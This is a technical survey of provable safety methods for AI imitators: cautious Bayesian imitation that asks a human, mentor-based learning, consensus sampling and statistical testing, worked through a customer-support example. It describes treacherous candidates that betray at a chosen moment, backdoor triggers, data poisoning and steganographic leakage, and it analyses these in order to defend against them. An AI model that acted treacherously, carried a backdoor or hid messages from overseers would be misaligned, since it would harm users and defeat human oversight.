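The true policy is in the top set whenever its current weight is at least α, because the combined weight of any group of candidates is at most 1. So it can drop out only if its weight falls below α, which means the reciprocal of its weight rises above 1/α. This reciprocal starts at 1/w and, on average, never increases as evidence arrives. By Ville's inequality, a version of Markov's inequality for such sequences, the probability that the true policy ever drops out is at most (1/w) ÷ (1/α) = α/w.

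This guarantee has the right order of quantifiers for safety, because a single probability covers the whole run, however long it is and whoever writes the emails. But once the true policy has dropped out, nothing limits the harm. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.001, the theorem allows a 10% chance of that. Suppose the worker's probability of a certain harmful reply is at most p in every context. Adding up the bounds over t replies, the chance of at least one such reply is at most

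2pt + α/w

If p is one in a billion and there are a million replies, the first term is 0.002. For the second term to be no larger, α must be at most 0.00002.

A smaller α lets more candidates into the top set. The set can contain at most 1/α candidates, because the candidate ranked n-th has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the top n. With α at 0.001, the limit is 1,000 candidates. The oldest rule for abstention has no such limit, so it abstained on almost every email when each order number had its own exceptional policy.

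Whether the limit helps depends on the prior. If the true policy has weight 0.01 and each exceptional policy has a weight 10³⁰ times smaller, a moderate α excludes all the exceptions. If the exceptions weigh as much as the true policy, w is only about 10⁻⁸, and the developer must choose an even smaller α to have any guarantee. All the exceptions then enter the top set, so the assistant would again ask about almost every new order number.

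### How often does the imitator ask?

Let |A| be the number of available actions and θₜ the query probability at step t. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues on queries is

expected value of Σₜ θₜ³ ≤ s, where s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is bounded over an unlimited number of steps, so queries must become rarer, although they may never stop. The bound holds in any environment, including one where people try to provoke as many queries as possible.

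The cube comes from how the imitator learns. When an ordinary Bayesian predictor sees every outcome, the squared disagreement among its top candidates has a finite expected total. The imitator sees the human act only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, and this contributes a third factor of θ.

The bound is extremely weak in practice. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, s is about 4.8 trillion. Hölder's inequality then limits the expected number of queries in t steps to about 16,900 × t^(2/3). This limit falls below one query per step only after 4.8 trillion steps, which would take 6.6 million years at 2,000 emails a day.

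Cohen and colleagues' own toy example went much better. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and for each client and feature she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This makes 3¹², or about half a million, candidate policies. A client quits if the recommendations start to look at least 100 times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the right one. (The threshold is so strict that a client who always wants a Michelin star quits after a single restaurant without one.)

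With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the agent about 487 times per run of 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client quit. No client wanted a recommendation in five eighths of the steps, which left nothing to disagree about, so the imitator queried the agent on about 4% of the recommendations. With a uniform prior, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The method can therefore perform far better than the theorem guarantees, at least when the true policy belongs to a small and tidy list.

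Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate. The only proof they found was roundabout, and they don't know whether a better one exists. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound in effect grows with the fourth power of 1/w. They suggest raising w by having the human handle the first steps alone. If each of her actions rules out half of the remaining weight, 20 actions could raise w from one in a million to nearly 1. This fails if the wrong candidates err at different times, because each action then rules out only one of them.

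### Rare events over a long run

Some harms result from a series of actions. The worker might avoid a lawsuit by never letting an argument with a customer escalate that far, and an imitator slightly more argumentative at every step might provoke one. Cohen and colleagues therefore also bound the probability of any event B that depends on everything said and done over t steps.

Each step multiplies the ratio between the imitator's and the demonstrator's probabilities by at most 1 + θ, which is at most 2. So an event can become at most 2ᵗ times more likely. To do better over long runs, they use the fact that queries become rarer. If p is the probability of B when the human acts throughout, then the probability that B happens with the imitator in charge, while the true policy always remains in the top set, is at most

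t² s / [ log( t² s / (27p) ) − 3 log log( 1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3 p^(1/3)) ) ]³

The bound approaches zero as p does, but only about as fast as the inverse cube of log(1/p). With the same numbers as before and 1,000 steps, t²s is about 4.8 × 10¹⁸, so the bound falls below 1 only if the bracket exceeds the cube root of this, 1.69 million. The two smaller terms in the bracket nearly cancel, so p has to be below about e^(−1,690,000), or one in 10^734,000. With the simple factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, p only has to be below about one in 10³⁰¹. The theorem improves on the simple factor only after about 14 trillion steps.

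Even with an ideal count of queries, multiplying the ratios would give a weak bound. In the travel agency, about 487 queries correspond to a combined factor between 10¹⁴⁶ and 10²¹¹, although no client quit. So the method's practical value for safety is the bound at each context, and the mathematics mostly doesn't cover harms that take many steps to develop.

In a related theorem, Cohen and colleagues show that the KL divergence between the imitator and the human over whole histories grows more slowly than the number of steps, as long as the true policy stays in the top set. The imitator's probabilities come first in this divergence, the reverse of the order in ordinary training, so it is infinite if the imitator ever does something that the human never would.

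Their results about whole histories also require *fairness*, meaning that neither the environment nor the human reacts to who chose the earlier actions. This condition fails if customers write differently once they suspect a machine, or if a worker becomes careless because she now sees only the strange emails.

Cohen and colleagues name realizability and the choice of α as the main weaknesses of their approach. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody knows w, and they have no general advice on estimating it. They also concede that a computational model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. They find it plausible that an imitator would still be safe if the best candidate made bad events unlikely, but they don't prove it.

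### Candidates that wait for the right moment

Cohen and colleagues also presented their imitator in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, as a way to limit what a treacherous candidate could achieve. Such a candidate copies the human faithfully until a well-chosen moment and then pursues its own goal. As long as the true policy is also in the top set, the treacherous candidate can't determine the imitator's action on its own. When it stops copying the human, it disagrees with the true policy, so the imitator asks the human, and her answer counts against the candidate.

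Much of the discussion under the post was about how many questions this takes. One commenter imagined N equally weighted candidates, only one of them right, and N decisions. If N is 1,000, then on 999 of the decisions one wrong candidate gives a different answer from the rest, and it is a new candidate each time. On the remaining decision, which the imitator can't identify, all 999 wrong candidates give the same catastrophic answer and only the right one differs. The candidates split 999 to 1 on every decision, so a safe imitator has to ask every time. The number of questions can therefore grow as fast as 1/w. The commenter thought w for a human could easily be below 2^(−10¹⁴).

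The authors agreed that no method can do better in this case, and that their own bound is worse. But they considered the case unrealistic for early learning, when one paragraph of human text would rule out at least half of the candidates given more weight than the true one. Ruling out candidates takes many questions only when those remaining all predict well and err on purpose, at different times.

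Another commenter sketched an algorithm with a better bound, for a human who has two possible actions and always does the same thing in a given context. Suppose treacherous candidates have a combined prior weight of at most b. The imitator acts if the remaining candidates for one action outweigh those for the other by more than b, or if all of them agree. Otherwise it asks the human. Treacherous candidates don't have enough weight to overturn a margin greater than b. Early on, every question splits the remaining weight nearly in half. Later, every question removes at least one candidate, and only about b/w are left. The imitator therefore asks roughly log(1/b) + b/w questions in total, which is about a thousand if b is 1% and w is one in 100,000.

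So the important quantity is the ratio of treacherous to truthful weight. The commenter who had posed the 1,000-candidate case accepted the sketch but thought the ratio might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because the honest policy might well take 100 more bits to describe than some treacherous one. The authors replied that the honest policy should be shorter, because a treacherous candidate has to compute both what the human would do and when to betray her. The commenter answered that part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. They didn't resolve this, and doing so seems to require knowing much more about how learners represent people.

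Another objection was that nobody trains neural networks this way. Ordinary training searches for one good network and doesn't keep a weighted list of alternatives. One participant first wrote that the paper had assumed the whole problem away, but withdrew the criticism after learning that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, not the finished model. He became more enthusiastic about the research, but still expected most of the danger to come from the ways real training isn't Bayesian. Even if someone built the weighted list, running many candidates for every decision could multiply the computation required.

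The sketch also assumes that asking the human is always safe. One commenter worried that many well-behaved systems might stop and ask at the same moment, leaving only badly behaved ones running. The support company would face a similar problem if 500 transfer requests arrived on a morning when the worker was ill.

### A stricter anchor for reinforcement learning

Developers often improve an imitator with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and penalise the new policy for its KL divergence from the imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) proposes measuring this divergence from Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator.

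As long as the human's policy is in the top set, the cautious imitator's lowest plausible probabilities never exceed the human's. The penalty for moving away from these probabilities is therefore at least as large as the penalty for moving away from the human, which is what the developer wanted to measure. An ordinary Bayesian imitator doesn't have this property, because it averages over candidates and may give some probability to an action the human would never take. The paper describes the cautious approach with the principle "Don't do anything I might never do".

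The drawback is that the lowest probabilities may add up to much less than 1. If they add up to a half, every policy that always acts has a divergence of at least log 2, or 0.69, from them. The paper concludes that the system must be allowed to refuse to act, so it again needs someone to take over when it refuses.

### When nearby contexts have similar safe actions

Plaut and colleagues avoid placing a prior over humans, partly because Bayesian updating usually takes too much computation. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* models the human as a *mentor* who always takes the same action, d(x), in context x. μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step after action a, given that none has happened yet. The product of these chances over all T steps is the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The goal is for the learner's overall chance to approach the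 mentor's as T grows, while the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor for help falls to zero.

The learner never observes μ. It sees only what the mentor does when asked. It can still learn, because of an assumption called *local generalization*:

| μ(x, d(x)) − μ(x, d(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

If the mentor's action was safe in one context, copying it in a similar context is nearly as safe. For example, if L is 2 and two contexts are 0.01 apart, copying the action adds at most two percentage points to the risk. The mentor may act very differently in two similar contexts, as long as each action would be nearly as safe in the other context.

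The two emails about access to an old address, which differ only by the word "not", would again need to be far apart. Plaut and colleagues argue that the learner only has to measure how far a new context is from earlier ones, in some representation that satisfies the assumption, and doesn't need to know how to represent contexts or what L is.

### Why similarity alone is not enough

Local generalization alone does not make safe learning possible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that asks the mentor for help at a rate falling to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would.

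Their construction has two actions and draws contexts uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, which it divides into f equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe throughout, and which action that is doesn't depend on the other sections. The other action is also perfectly safe at the section's edges, but its safety falls gradually to 1 − L/(2f) at the middle. Because both actions are perfectly safe at the edges, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

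A learner that hasn't asked a question in a section has to guess there, and it guesses wrong half the time. Suppose L = 1, the interval has 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. At least 9,000 sections then contain no question, and the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess adds an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. Together they leave the learner with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

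The number of sections must be neither too small nor too large. With too few, the learner can ask in every section. With as many sections as steps, each mistake is so small that even a learner who is always wrong keeps a chance of at least e^(−L/2), or 61% for L = 1. With an intermediate number, the learner can't ask enough questions to learn, and the mistakes are still large enough to add up.

The mentor's policy therefore has to come from a known class that isn't too complex. Plaut and colleagues consider two versions. In one, the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are smoothed, so nobody can choose an exact context. In the other, an adversary may choose every context, but the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This dimension is infinite for a refund limit on a continuous scale,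 because an adversary can force a mistake on every request.

The guarantee also requires local generalization. If any departure from the mentor's action could make catastrophe certain, the learner would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, even with smoothed inputs and a finite VC dimension.

### Few mistakes, and none far from home

Their algorithm combines a standard method of online learning, *Hedge*, with a test of distance. It approximates the class with a finite list of policies and gives each a weight. At each step it does the following:

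1. With a fixed probability, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights, and see which action it recommends.
3. Take that action if the mentor took the same action in a recorded context within a distance r. If there is no such context, ask the mentor and record the answer.

Hedge keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance test limits how much each one adds to the risk. If the learner takes the wrong action, the mentor took the same action in a situation within distance r of the current one, so the mistake adds at most L × r to the risk.

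Let n now be the number of dimensions of the context, not the number of demonstrations. Over the whole run, the added probability of catastrophe is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to factors for L, log T, the complexity of the class and the smoothness of the inputs. The bound on questions has another factor that depends on how spread out the contexts are. Without any of these factors, the formulas give the following values for a million steps.

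| | 1 dimension | 10 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Distance r within which the learner may copy | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Mistakes | 100 | 2 |
| Questions to the mentor | 100,000 | 720,000 |
| Added probability of catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.52 |

The missing factors make the bounds worse. Log T alone is 13.8, which raises 0.01 to 0.14 and makes the bound for ten dimensions useless. The numbers of questions are less of an overestimate than they look, because the algorithm really does ask that often at random, and the distance test can add more.

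With ten dimensions, the share of random questions falls to 10% only after 10⁴² steps. If the support company summarised each email by 1,000 numbers, the assistant would ask the worker about 99.7% of the first million emails. The method is therefore not a practical way for a company to save time, but the theorem proves that a learner can eventually become independent without first causing a catastrophe. Earlier theory had not proved this without Bayesian methods.

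### When actions change what comes next

These results compare the learner and the mentor on the same sequence of contexts, which hides one kind of failure. If the learner gets into a situation where every action is equally bad, it does as well as the mentor would from then on, even though the mentor would never have got there.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues compare two separate runs from the same start, one controlled by the learner and one by the mentor. They illustrate the difficulty of learning by trial and error with an environment that has two actions. One leads to "Heaven", with high reward forever, and the other to "Hell", with low reward forever. The learner can't find out which is which by experiment without risking Hell, but it can find out by asking the mentor once.

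Their proof connects four kinds of learning problem in three steps:

- Any learner that does well when it sees every correct answer can be turned into one that sees only a random sample of answers.
- Adding the distance test to such a learner makes it avoid catastrophe.
- Any learner that is guaranteed to avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even when actions are irreversible.

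The last step is surprising because avoiding disaster usually doesn't require being good at a job. It works because the learner never sees μ, so its guarantee holds simultaneously for every μ that satisfies local generalization. For any set of states, we can choose a μ that measures the chance of the next state falling in that set. The guarantee then keeps the learner's states close to those the mentor would have reached, and the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe.

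This also means the developer doesn't have to define a catastrophe. Verification and safety layers need an exact description of harm, but this approach relies instead on the mentor's actions and the assumption about similarity.

The new proof changes the rates. For a million steps, again without the other factors, they compare as follows.

| Version | Dimensions | Questions | Added probability of catastrophe |
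|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2025 | 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2024 | 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 2025 | 10 | 530,000 | 0.53 |

If each step is worth up to 1, the shortfall in reward is about 0.03 per step in one dimension and 0.53 in ten.

Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Building the finite list of policies takes a lot of computation, and when contexts have many dimensions, the bounds barely improve on asking the human constantly. They expect that an initial set of demonstrations, such as the support company's 100,000 records, could help a lot, but their theory assumes the system starts with none.

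They also assume that the learner measures distances perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has. In their example, if the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm, a good representation has to place images of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot far apart. The learner would in effect have to know which small differences matter to a doctor, which is much of what it was supposed to learn from her.

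### Comparing the two approaches

| | Cohen and colleagues | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The human | May vary her actions | Always takes the same action in a given context |
| Her policy | Has positive weight in the prior | Belongs to a known class of limited complexity |
| Contexts | Any | Any if the Littlestone dimension is finite, otherwise smoothed |
| What the developer must get right | The prior and α | The class and the measure of distance |
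| Limit on questions in T steps | Order T^(2/3), with an enormous constant | Order T^(5/6) in one dimension, close to T in many |
| What "safe" means | No action becomes more than twice as likely as under the human | The total chance of catastrophe approaches the human's |

Both approaches assume realizability. Plaut and colleagues avoid the prior, but the mentor's policy must still be in the class they start with.

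Cohen and colleagues' guarantee suits the support assistant better, because the worker's replies vary and the company cares about a particular email that a thief may choose. A limit of twice her rate in each context is meaningful even if her rate is one in a billion, whereas a guarantee that the total chance of catastrophe rises by at most 0.01 would permit ten million times that rate over the run. But if a wrong action does only slight damage in familiar situations, as when a robot pushes a box a little too hard, distance is easier to define than a prior over people.

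Neither approach makes the assistant safer than the worker in the contexts where it defers to her. If she would hand over the account in 1% of transfer requests, a thief who makes the assistant defer still has a 1% chance of getting it.

Engineers have also tested simpler rules for asking. Cohen and colleagues review several experiments in which such rules greatly reduced human effort with limited losses, all in environments that restart after a failure. In simulated driving, Zhang and Cho trained a second model to predict the imitator's error and asked for help when the prediction exceeded a threshold. Hoque and colleagues noticed that people dislike being interrupted for a single decision, so their system keeps asking until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold. The human answers more questions in total but takes over fewer times. The support worker might prefer this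 too, since to answer even one message mid-thread she has to read everything the assistant has already said.

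## Does agreement among several imitators protect each context?

Suppose the company trains three assistants, and one of them hands over the account whenever an email quotes order number 20418833. If the company picks an assistant at random for each email, a thief who knows the number succeeds about a third of the time. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a way to combine the assistants that would reduce this to about 2%, even if nobody knows which assistant is bad.

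### Sending only what several models would write

*Consensus sampling* needs k models that can each draw a reply and calculate the probability of any reply that another model draws. Language models can do this by multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens. The developer chooses a number s of models to rely on and a limit R on the number of attempts. For each email, the procedure is:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a reply from it.
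2. Calculate how probable this reply is under each of the k models.
3. Send the reply with probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these numbers, divided by the mean of all k.
4. If the reply is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

If all the models assign a reply the same probability, the ratio is 1. If only one of three models assigns it any probability and s is 2, the ratio is 0. Cohen and colleagues' imitator also uses the lowest probabilities among its candidate models, but it defers to the human with the remaining probability.

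The proof of safety is short. Write f(y) for the mean probability of reply y under all k models, and g(y) for the mean of the s lowest. A round draws y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it sends y with probability g(y). Over at most R rounds, the probability of sending y is at most R g(y). Now take any set U of unsafe replies and the s models that are least likely to produce something in U. Their mean probability for any reply y is at least g(y), since g(y) averages the s lowest. Adding up over all replies in U gives

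probability of an unsafe reply ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

where a model's risk is its own probability of giving a reply in U.

Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all replies. Each round succeeds with probability Z, so the procedure abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Suppose there are three models, s is 2, R is 10, and the two safest models have a risk of one in a million. The combined risk is then at most one in 100,000. If Z is 0.3, the procedure abstains with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Knowing Z also improves the bound, because the exact factor is (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which is 3.2 here, rather than R, which is 10.

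Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can abstain less often without a larger worst-case factor.

### Who has to be safe, and where

The theorem holds at every prompt, including one that a thief has chosen after months of study. It also holds for every set U of unsafe replies at once, so nobody has to list those replies or write a program to recognise them. However, it requires s of the models to be safe at the prompt in question.

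The s safe models can differ from one context to another. If each of the three assistants has a different bad order number, none is safe in every context, but any given context has at least two safe assistants. The next table shows what happens when an email quotes a number that triggers some of the assistants. In this example, the worker hands over the account in 1% of transfer requests, s is 2 and R is 10.

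| Assistants with this bad number | Account handed over | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1% | never |
| 1 of 3 | 2% | 0.09% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.7% | 0.09% |
| 3 of 3 | 99.9% | never |

With s set to 1, the procedure needs only one safe assistant, but one bad assistant can force it to abstain. In the example with one bad assistant, it would abstain about 90% of the time and hand over the account 9.5% of the time, close to the 10% limit.

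For imitators, a model's risk in a context is at most the worker's risk plus the model's total variation distance from her in that context. The combined risk is therefore at most R times the sum of her risk and the average distance of the s closest models. If that average is 0.01 and she never does the harm, ten rounds allow a risk of up to 10%. So these models also have to be very close to her in that context, which an average-case guarantee for each one doesn't ensure.

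The bound covers one reply at a time, so the risk still adds up if a thief keeps trying. Kalai and colleagues also exclude harms that arise over several interactions.

### Messages hidden in pictures

Kalai and colleagues are most interested in harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as *steganography*, which means hiding a secret message in ordinary-looking text or images. They first tested their method on strings of 64 random bits. One safe source made each bit a 1 half the time, and the other did so 52% of the time. An unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 secret positions to spell a message. They ran 20,000 trials for each message length and each R from 1 to 5.

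The method suppressed longer messages more strongly. It can't suppress a one-bit message, because safe sources produce it by chance half the time. For a 16-bit message and R = 5, the formulas above imply that fewer than one string in 10,000 contains the message, compared with about a third if the source is picked at random. In exchange, the method abstains about 6% of the time.

In the second experiment, the image model Janus-Pro-7B generated pictures for 30 prompts. The unsafe source used the same model but hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each picture, and a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. Picking a source at random would send such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling never sent one in 30 trials, and it abstained 37% of the time with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and never with four. With so few trials, the true rate of unsafe pictures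 could still be as high as 12%.

Both safe sources in this test were the same model with the same prompt, so their probabilities matched exactly. This makes Z equal to ½, and theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, roughly as observed. The experiment therefore confirms that the mechanism works, but it does not measure how well separately trained models overlap.

Kalai and colleagues also limit how much a bad model can leak. Their sampler behaves exactly as if the safe models drew R replies and the bad models could only influence which of these it sends, if any. That choice has R + 1 options, so it can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 4, this is about 2.32 bits per reply, so leaking the 67-bit card number would take at least 29 replies.

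### How much do language models overlap?

Consensus sampling extends a method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) for keeping models from reproducing copyrighted works. The method splits the training data into two parts and trains a model on each. A work that occurs only once is missing from one part, so one of the models is very unlikely to reproduce it. The combined model gives each text a probability proportional to the lower of the two models' probabilities, which corresponds to s = 1. At any prompt, the combined model is at most 1/(1 − TV) times as likely to reproduce the work as the model that never saw it, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) argues that this kind of guarantee doesn't extend to many prompts taken together.

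Splitting the data might also help against poisoning. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor but 100 did not. If a company randomly divided data containing 250 such documents among three training sets, each set would contain about 83 of them. The attacker could respond by adding three times as many poisoned documents, so this is a modest defence.

The method is only useful if the safe models give similar probabilities to the same replies. With three models, two of them safe, Z is at least half of 1 − TV, where TV is now the total variation distance between the two safe models. Suppose their vocabularies differ as slightly as those of the old and new customers in the section on coverage. Then TV is 0.38 for 100-word replies and 0.89 for 1,000-word replies. With ten rounds, the method abstains at most about 2% of the time for the shorter replies and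 57% for the longer ones.

Real models may differ more. Vyas and colleagues trained pairs of language models in the same way on separate parts of a large collection of web text. For the next token, log₂(1/(1 − TV)) averaged 0.228 bits for models with 350 million parameters and 0.508 bits for models with 125 million. If the sampler combines the models token by token and every token in a 100-token reply adds 0.228 bits, the risk can grow by a factor of 2^22.8, or about 7 million. Whole replies could overlap much more than this calculation implies, but Vyas and colleagues didn't measure that overlap.

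Kalai and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that even harmless models trained in the same way may overlap very little, which they call a crucial limitation. They also give a reason for hope. Two models may tend to use different punctuation, but both will probably continue in whichever style a reply has begun.

They suggest several ways to increase the overlap. For example, large models could write short hints, and a small model that is too weak to hide anything would use them to write the reply. Overlap is easier to get with short answers from a fixed set, because two models that make the same binary decision automatically overlap. The support company could have its assistants choose between "ask for proof" and "hand over" and then send a standard letter, as the table above in effect assumes.

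### Do imitators fail in the same places?

The group's safety depends on how often two assistants fail in the same context. Suppose each of three assistants fails in 0.01% of contexts. If the failures are independent, at least two assistants fail together in about three contexts out of 100 million. But if one assistant's failure means that each of the others has a 10% chance of failing in the same context, at least two fail together about a thousand times more often, and the group is only about three times safer than a single assistant. In the worst case, exactly two assistants share every failure, and the group fails in 0.015% of contexts, more often than one assistant alone.

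Even if the assistants' errors are independent, agreement among them does not protect every context. If there are 100 million order numbers and each assistant has 10,000 bad ones, we should expect about three numbers to be bad for two of the assistants by chance, and a thief needs only one of them.

Engineers have had this problem with ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program independently, and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, reports that 27 programmers each wrote a version and that, in a million tests, many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence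 level for the problem they used. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when required failure rates are extremely low.

Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found, across 130 models, that more capable models make more similar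 mistakes.

Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou adjusted for that in a study of 38 models, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). On their scale, 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs of models with the most similar writing averaged 0.167, and pairs with the least similar writing averaged 0.086. So choosing different models reduces shared failure but doesn't eliminate it.

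Voting does not remove such errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Consensus sampling, like voting, would approve a wrong answer that most of the models share.

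These studies measured mistakes on exam questions, and such mistakes are much more common than the failures that matter here. Rare failures could be more independent than exam mistakes if they come from chance differences in training, or less independent if they come from gaps in shared data. All three assistants learned from the same ten transfer requests, so I expect them to share many gaps. Splitting the records among the assistants would leave each with only about three transfer requests.

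Kalai and colleagues expect models that different groups train with different methods to fail more independently, but also to overlap less. The company needs assistants that agree on ordinary emails and fail on different rare ones, and nobody has shown how to train such assistants. Kalai and colleagues are more hopeful about defending against backdoors than against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models at once.

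### Can the sampler always answer?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant, *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, that never abstains. After R rejections, it keeps up to s of the rejected replies, those with the highest acceptance ratios. For each of these, it adds up the k − s highest model probabilities, and it sends the reply with the largest sum.

If ρ is the probability that this last step sends an unsafe reply, the paper's bound is

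risk ≤ R × average risk of the s safe models + (1 − Z)^R ρ

The paper assumes that fewer than half of the models are unsafe and calls the second term negligible because Z is positive and R can grow. But Z differs between prompts, and R is finite. In the earlier example, with Z = 0.3 and R = 10, the second term can be as high as 0.028, while the first is 0.00001. With the same R, the second term can be almost 1 at a prompt where Z is one in a million. The formula still holds at every prompt, but it doesn't guarantee low risk where Z is very small.

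The last step also seems easy to exploit when the safe models barely overlap. Every rejected reply then has a ratio close to zero, so the ratios hardly distinguish good replies from bad ones. A malicious assistant can win the final comparison by putting all of its probability on a single email, because an ordinary assistant spreads its probability over a vast number of possible emails.

A theorem of Kalai and colleagues shows that no final step can avoid this problem. Any sampler that never abstains has a worst-case factor of at least 1/Z, and ordinary consensus sampling achieves exactly this factor if it keeps trying until it accepts a reply. The factor is 3.3 at a prompt where Z is 0.3 and a million where Z is one in a million.

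The paper's experiments used simulated unsafe models and counted a result as safe if the reply came from a safe model. Consensus sampling scored badly on this measure because abstentions did not count as safe. Subtracting the published rates from 100% gives the share of replies that came from unsafe models.

| Unsafe models | Method | Reply from a safe model | Abstained | Reply from an unsafe model |
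|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| Fewer than half | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Colluding | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Colluding | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The new method answers far more often, but it also sends about twice as many replies from unsafe models. Some of those replies may be harmless, since an unsafe model can write an ordinary email.

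The support company can avoid silence more safely by sending the worker the emails on which the sampler abstains. With Z at 0.3 and ten rounds, she would get about 56 of each day's 2,000 emails.

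## Can testing bound the harm in rare contexts?

Suppose the support company sends its finished assistant 100,000 new emails from the training distribution and finds no reply that gives an account to the wrong person. If the assistant makes that mistake with probability p per email, the chance of seeing no mistakes is (1 − p)^100,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003%. The company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.003%. If n independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

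This limit doesn't depend on how the company trained the assistant, so it doesn't require realizability. It is also much tighter than the bound from Foster and colleagues' average-case theorem, which, with log(|Π|/δ) at 1,000, allowed a harm rate of 2,000/n when the worker never does the harm. The test's limit is tighter because it covers only the policy that training selected, while the theorem has to cover every policy that training might have selected. But the test requires someone who can recognise a harmful reply.

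### What a clean test leaves open

The limit applies to the average failure rate across all the emails in the test. One email in 10,000 is a transfer request, so an assistant could hand over the account in 30% of transfer requests and still have an overall failure rate of 0.003%. The ten or so transfer requests in the test give a limit of 26% for such requests. The company can lower this limit to 0.1% if it stages 3,000 transfer requests and sees no failures, but the lower limit applies only to requests like the staged ones.

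A longer deployment requires more tests. At 2,000 emails a day, the assistant answers 730,000 a year. To show with 95% confidence that it will give away at most one account a year on average, the company needs about 2.2 million tests in which the assistant gives away no accounts, three times the number of emails it expects in a year.

If customers' emails change after the launch, the limit rises to 3C/n, where C is the coverage ratio. This limit is useless against a thief who knows a bad order number or holds the key to a cryptographic backdoor.

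The company must also avoid testing version after version until one passes by chance, then releasing it. An assistant with a failure rate of exactly 3/n passes the test 5% of the time. If the company tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

### Rare emails and rare replies

Two assistants can have the same one-in-a-million failure rate for different reasons. One might hand over the account every time it sees a certain kind of email, which makes up a millionth of the total. The other might have a one-in-a-million chance of handing over the account whatever email it sees. Random testing can't distinguish them, but a thief who knows the first assistant's weakness needs only one email, while he would need a million attempts on average against the second.

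The remedies differ too. If the assistant always picks its most probable reply instead of drawing one at random, the one-in-a-million replies disappear, but the bad kind of email still causes harm every time.

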